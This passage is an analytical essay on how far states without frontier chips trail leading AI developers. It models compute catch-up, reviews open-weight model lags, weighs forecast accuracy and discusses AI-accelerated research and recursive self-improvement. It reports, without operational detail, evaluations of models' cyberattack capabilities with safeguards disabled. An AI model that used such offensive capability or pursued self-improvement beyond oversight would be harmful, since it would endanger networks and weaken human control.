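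The performance effect explains why that state would still be behind. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a year of better methods adds about 0.3 to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The leader gets this improvement too. If it trains with 21 times as much compute as the follower, which is the ratio between the two clusters above, its advantage is:

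0.168 × ln 21 ≈ 0.51

The frontier has advanced by about 0.55 a year, so the follower is about 11 months behind. The values of k from the individual Llama families give a range of 8 to 13 months. Better methods do not shorten this lag if both sides have them, and the lag grows if the leader adds compute faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. A follower whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, would fall behind by another two and a half months each year. Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, so the real figure may be smaller.

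An 11-month lag is surprisingly short for a 21-fold disadvantage in compute. The lag is short because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, which means each doubling adds the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues fitted that relationship to benchmark scores, so it may understate the disadvantage in practical work that benchmarks cover badly.

How much the lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is of little use. In direct competition, however, even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards. An older model may therefore be good enough for a tax office but not for cyber defence.

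### How far open-weight models trail

The most direct evidence of how far followers lag is the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The lag is the number of days between the two models' releases.

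On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

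Ergo's score matches Claude Fable 5's, one of the two models that foreign users lost access to in June. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, less than six months after Fable 5 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's score a month earlier. By this measure, a state that lost access in June can now download an equally capable model that nobody can switch off. K3.1 Pro is about the same size as Kimi K3, so it should need similar hardware.

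Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capability index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The private benchmarks mentioned above suggest the true gap could be considerably longer. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A three-month lag also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to, because frontier progress almost doubled in speed in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

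These lags show what Moonshot and Amazon can do, and both have far more chips and experience than most governments. A state can use the lags to judge how good a model it can run, but not how good a model it could train.

### Methods that leading developers keep secret

All these projections assume that followers eventually get the leaders' methods. Pilz and colleagues warn that large developers make proprietary advances, which widen the gap. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a leader with a year's worth of methods that the follower lacked would extend the lag by about six and a half months.

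The short lag of open-weight models suggests that secrets have not protected the leaders for long so far. Opinions differ on why. American developers and security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and have stepped up their countermeasures. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and a more efficient form of attention. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the accusation, because Moonshot improved its model even after the countermeasures tightened.

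This is only weak evidence. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3, which Moonshot released in July, before the latest measures. The main change was much more reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro does show that a developer outside the United States can make rapid progress in the phase of training where leading developers publish least. It also exposes a weakness in the efficiency estimates. They mostly count only the compute used in initial training, so K3.1 Pro would seem to have improved without any additional compute.

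Some advantages are harder to copy. Published weights come with a model's architecture but not its training data or the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured progress. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A state with a few thousand civil servants using its system could not collect as much feedback.

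A state can avoid part of the problem by starting from an open-weight model and training it further on its own laws, languages and administrative work. It then benefits from the original training data without needing access to it, and needs only a fraction of the compute. Developers may still stop publishing new weights, however. According to Interconnects, the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If publication ended, the state could keep and improve the last model it had downloaded, but further progress would depend on its own researchers and published methods. In that case, it should plan with the threefold or sixfold rows of the table, even if followers have recently done better.

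## When capacity could become widely available: projections and their record

A state with a fixed stock of chips can eventually train today's models, because better methods keep reducing the compute required. Most states will also buy chips, and some want to match a frontier that keeps advancing. A short calculation combining these trends gives a rough date for when a state could have enough computing power. How much to trust that date depends on how accurate past forecasts of these trends have been.

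### A model of catching up

Let R be the compute the target needs today, and S the compute used in the largest training run the state can do today. Each year, the state's capacity grows by a factor of g, the largest frontier runs grow by a factor of f, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e.

Take a fixed target first, such as a model that already exists. After t years the state can do a run of S × g^t, while the target needs only R ÷ e^t. These are equal when:

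t = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ ln(g × e)

If the target is the frontier itself, the leaders' runs grow to R × f^t. The factor e drops out, because the leaders use the better methods too:

t = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ ln(g ÷ f)

This formula gives a date only if g is larger than f. If they are equal, the gap stays the same, and if g is smaller, the gap keeps widening.

In the first section's example, the target needs ten times the state's current capacity. Each year, that capacity grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold. The state reaches the fixed target in about 1.1 years. It catches up with the frontier in about ten years if frontier runs double in size each year, and never if they quadruple. The table changes one input at a time.

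| Change to the example | Wait for a fixed target | Wait for the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| None (R/S = 10, g = 2.5, e = 3, f = 2) | 14 months | 10 years |
| Target needs 100 times the state's capacity | 27 months | 21 years |
| State's capacity grows 2-fold a year | 15 months | Never |
| State's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | 12 months | 5 years |
| Methods improve 6-fold a year | 10 months | 10 years |
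| Methods improve 20-fold a year | 7 months | 10 years |
| Frontier runs grow 1.5-fold a year | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| Frontier runs grow 2.4-fold a year | 14 months | 56 years |

For a fixed target, the efficiency gain matters most because its plausible range is so wide. But the wait is fairly short in every row, and even a state with a hundredth of the compute it needs would reach the target in a little over two years.

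How long a state would take to reach the frontier depends almost entirely on the difference between g and f, and nobody knows either number well enough to tell a wait of five years from one of fifty. A one-off purchase that doubles the state's capacity would let it reach the fixed target only four months sooner, but the frontier three years sooner if f is 2.

The size of the target is also uncertain. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The next table shows how long the owner of such a cluster would have to wait to start a run matching each of three larger models, if the cluster's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year.

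| Compute the model takes with today's methods | Wait if methods improve 3-fold a year | Wait if they improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (ceiling for most Claude models of 2026) | 7 months | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 17 months | 12 months |
| 10^28 FLOP (four months on two gigawatts of GB200s) | 34 months | 26 months |

These waits cover only the final run. If the whole project takes five times as much compute, as in the earlier illustration, each wait is seven to ten months longer. To reach 10^28 FLOP, the owner would also have to pay for an expansion to between 70,000 and 140,000 H100-equivalents.

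### How long frontier developers can outgrow the chip supply

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply as long as they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory included, their combined share was probably under half. Smaller developers, companies serving open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media probably used much of the rest.

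OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more per watt. The world's stock of computing power grew threefold in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they have about 80% within five years.

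That may be generous, since chip sales have recently grown only 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in three years, around the end of 2028. The AI Corner reports that Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects concentration even sooner, with two companies controlling most usable compute within two years. It says he puts growth at threefold a year for the frontier developers and twofold for everyone else. To reach a majority in two years at those rates, the two companies would already need to hold over 30%. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic held 15 to 20% at the end of 2025, so Patel's date looks a little early.

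Once AI developers hold most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that to keep it growing fourfold a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

In the long run, f should therefore fall towards the growth rate of the chip supply, which is between two- and threefold a year. A follower state that buys chips in line with world supply would then increase its compute at the same rate as the leaders, so the gap would stop widening but would not close. To close it, the state would have to raise its share of the world's compute while the leaders' share fell, and not every state can do that at once.

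Before their own growth slows, the leaders could also slow the growth of everyone else's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, compute outside the two companies grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth. A government that waited for this constraint to ease could see its own g fall just when it wanted to buy.

The limit applies to a developer's total compute, not to its largest run. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so OpenAI could make its runs up to 50 times larger without buying more chips. But Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic has felt little need to make its runs larger. If frontier runs stopped growing, f would be 1 and the state in the example would have enough compute to match them in two and a half years, though it would still lack the leaders' methods.

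### How many states and models

One reasonable threshold for "widely available" is that twenty states outside the United States and China could each do the job on chips that they or their own companies control.

The capacity to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days is far from widely available today. Even Munich's Industrial AI Cloud would need about four months. Poleg's chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that models from the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch AI's database.

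By the end of 2028, better methods should cut the hardware for an equally capable model to between 900 and 3,600 H100s, which would cost $39 million to $155 million at the price used earlier. CNAS found that disclosed investment outside the top ten countries rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Twenty states could probably afford the final run, but a complete development programme would cost $190 million to $770 million, which would be too expensive for many of them.

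Published forecasts count models instead of states. Researchers made them mainly to estimate how many models a regulation with a fixed compute threshold would cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By the start of 2030, it projected more than 200, with a range from about 60 to 500.

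Epoch AI first calculates the size of each year's largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then spreads the other models below that maximum in the same pattern as past models, and counts how many exceed the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and by 2030 it uses a cluster that costs $200 billion.

The projected number of models *near* the frontier barely changes. Epoch AI projects that models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run will increase by 11% a year, to 11 models in 2030. Kumar and Manning's equivalent figure stays at 14 to 16 a year until 2028. Both forecasts therefore suggest that a fixed level of compute will quickly become available to many developers, while only a small group will operate at the frontier.

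### How the forecasts have done

Sieker counted 36 models above 10^25 FLOP by October 2025, released over two and a half years. To reach 77 by the end of 2026, developers would have to release 41 more in about 14 months, more than double the earlier pace. That is possible, given how many companies now train large models.

The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to check. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Kaplan has since disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 were below it. Forecasters who extrapolated fourfold or faster growth would have expected a leading developer's models to be well above 10^26 by now. The true number of models above that level could therefore be closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to the median of 30, although Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors.

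Cost projections from 2024 also have a mixed record. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a CNAS report by Paul Scharre, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall to about a thousandth within five years, or fourfold a year. With better methods cutting compute needs sixfold a year and hardware prices falling 1.4-fold, costs have actually fallen about 8.5-fold a year. That is roughly 360-fold since the report appeared, instead of the 45-fold it implied. But if better methods have cut compute needs only threefold a year, the projection was almost exactly right.

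Scharre also expected frontier training runs to reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. An estimated 25 times GPT-4's compute puts Grok 4 ahead of that schedule, little more than two years after GPT-4, but most of Anthropic's models are far behind it.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite another 2024 projection, by Cottier and colleagues, that the largest single runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $95 million if the owner spreads the price of the hardware over four years, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 10^27 FLOP. The largest developers could well spend that much next year. But a company can evidently stay at the frontier for a tenth of that amount, though nothing in the projection suggested it could.

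Forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

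If capability came sooner than forecasters expected while at least one leader used less compute than outsiders thought, methods probably improved faster than forecasters had assumed. This helps a state with a fixed capability target, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it. The state should still be careful when correcting for the error, because a forecaster who underestimated progress for 18 months can easily overestimate it for the next 18.

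### Why these forecasts go wrong

Secrecy about training compute affects every estimate of R. Even in 2023, when developers published more than they do now, only 44 of the 70 new models that Epoch AI considered notable had a compute figure. Epoch AI looks for models above 10^25 FLOP among the releases of companies known to have enough hardware, the top of benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models. This works well for finding models but not for measuring their compute, and it misses unannounced models. A tenfold error in R moves the projected date for reaching a fixed target by 10 to 14 months.

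Growth rates are unstable, partly because they combine companies that grow at very different speeds. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up only because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, a rate that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. Epoch AI thought that was almost certainly unsustainable. Revenue pays for chips, so any forecast of f that starts from such a quarter will be far too high.

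Chips take time to install, so less compute is in operation than has been sold. In May, Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, up from its earlier estimate of under 16 million. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and if it took six, about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A state building its first large data centre would probably take longer. If the stock sold grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay makes the operating stock 37% smaller than the stock sold.

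Governments can change export rules faster than forecasters can revise their projections. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes and capped imports for everyone else. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning chose that threshold for their forecast partly because of the framework, and published the forecast in April. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May, before its main obligations took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Its import caps could have cut g sharply for dozens of countries. With no new chips, the wait for the fixed target in the first example rises from 14 months to 25.

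Developers have also moved compute from initial training to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning when a model answers. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model, because R1 is V3 with further training. By the same rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not count as a new model, since it shares K3's base. The rule was sensible in early 2025, when initial training took most of the compute. Today, a state that used such counts to size its cluster would have too few chips for reinforcement learning and for serving a model that reasons at length.

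### Could self-improvement put the frontier out of reach?

In the formula for catching up with the frontier, better methods cancel out because leaders and followers both have them. They would stop cancelling out if the leaders' own models became an important source of new methods. A developer with the best models could then improve its methods faster than anyone else, use them to build a better model, and repeat the process. If the leader's methods improve by a factor e_L each year and the state's by e_S, the wait becomes:

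t = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ ln((g × e_S) ÷ (f × e_L))

In the first example, the state catches up in ten years if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the compute used in frontier runs doubles each year. With the same growth in compute, if the state's methods also improve sixfold a year and the leader's improve tenfold, the state never catches up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an end point in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks this "recursive self-improvement" is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. At a July 2025 workshop that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* summarises, some researchers saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as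 an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

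Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

An eightfold increase in code alongside a twofold increase in the rate of progress suggests that writing code was never the main constraint on research. The twofold figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, that lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence also comes from well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate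 than choosing what to research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help rival developers go faster. The redactions make the estimate harder to trust, but they also suggest that Anthropic has methods its competitors lack and expects to benefit from keeping them secret.

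Some readers draw much stronger conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR was more cautious about Anthropic's earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, and agreed with Anthropic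 that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to an article that month by the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

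The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, not for a model that builds its successor alone. Still, Kavukcuoglu's remark weakens the October report as evidence that AI assistance makes little difference.

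Suppose METR is right and the frontier now advances at twice its old speed, while a follower that started 11 months behind keeps to the old pace. The gap on Ho and colleagues' capability scale would double within a year and triple within two, but the lag in months would grow from 11 to only about 18 after two years. The lag in months can therefore look stable while the follower falls far behind in capability.

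So far followers have sped up too. Open-weight models still trail the frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's index, even though METR dates the acceleration to October 2025. Moonshot and its competitors can also use AI for their own research and learn from each model the leaders release. The small gap would be much weaker evidence that followers can keep up if leaders stopped releasing their best models, because leaders could then use those models for research while followers had nothing new to copy.

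Compute could strengthen or weaken the feedback. Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments need a lot of compute. If experiments become the bottleneck, having many automated researchers will add little, and progress will slow to the pace at which developers get chips. But the leaders have far more chips than any follower, so the same bottleneck would help them keep their lead, and a state cannot count on it to close the gap.

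### Last year's model

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a state could keep pace with the frontier, even without AI self-improvement. They argue that methods improve so quickly that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, and that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026. In their view, a determined state can therefore "always build last year's model". But the cost of staying at the frontier compounds every year, and doing so also takes know-how that a state cannot simply buy. They accept that shortages of power, capital and data may slow the leaders, but expect the frontier to keep advancing.

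Britain, their example of a capable but dependent state, fits the catch-up model well. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030. Capacity grew about tenfold within a year of the announcement, mostly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. If both figures use the same baseline, the rest of the plan is less than a doubling over four years, or about 1.2-fold growth a year.

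Isambard-AI draws roughly 5 megawatts, enough for about 4,000 H100s at the power per chip used earlier. If Britain devoted the whole machine to one model and its compute grew as planned, it could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 13 to 20 months. It would never catch up with a frontier that grew 1.5-fold or more a year. In practice, researchers on hundreds of projects would object to losing the machine for three months, and the British consortium now building an open-weight national model on it has to share it with other users.

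The word "always" is too strong, however. Last year's frontier run took 1 ÷ f of the compute that today's takes, and better methods have since divided the amount needed for the same model by e. A state can therefore build last year's model if it has at least 1 ÷ (f × e) of the compute that a frontier run takes today. If frontier runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, that share is one-twelfth. To stay exactly one year behind, the state's compute must also grow fourfold a year. If it grows only 2.5-fold, the lag lengthens by more than two months each year.

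In other respects Woodward and Rogoyski may be too gloomy. Their halving time of eight months is a cautious figure for followers. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, one-fortieth of the frontier's compute would be enough for last year's model. People can also carry know-how between countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, which leaves more of them for other countries to recruit.

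Their comparison with satellite navigation is useful, but it supports a narrower point than the one they make. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to the American GPS because the United States could deny them the signal. Those projects succeeded, but the standard they had to match was nearly fixed. GPS was not becoming several times better every year, and an accurate position is just as useful from a system completed twenty years late.

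Whether last year's model is good enough depends on which model an opponent has. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, on cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times. In a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about half of the flaws. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results. A state facing an attacker with such a model would find a lag of a few months hard to accept.

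Woodward and Rogoyski also consider that AI's cyber capabilities might level off, which would keep an older model good enough for longer. They would welcome a plateau but advise against planning on one, since predictions of a plateau have repeatedly been premature. Similar caution applies to the self-improvement argument, which points the other way. A state that buys no chips because it thinks the race is already lost would also give up the fixed targets, which it can reach however fast the leaders move.
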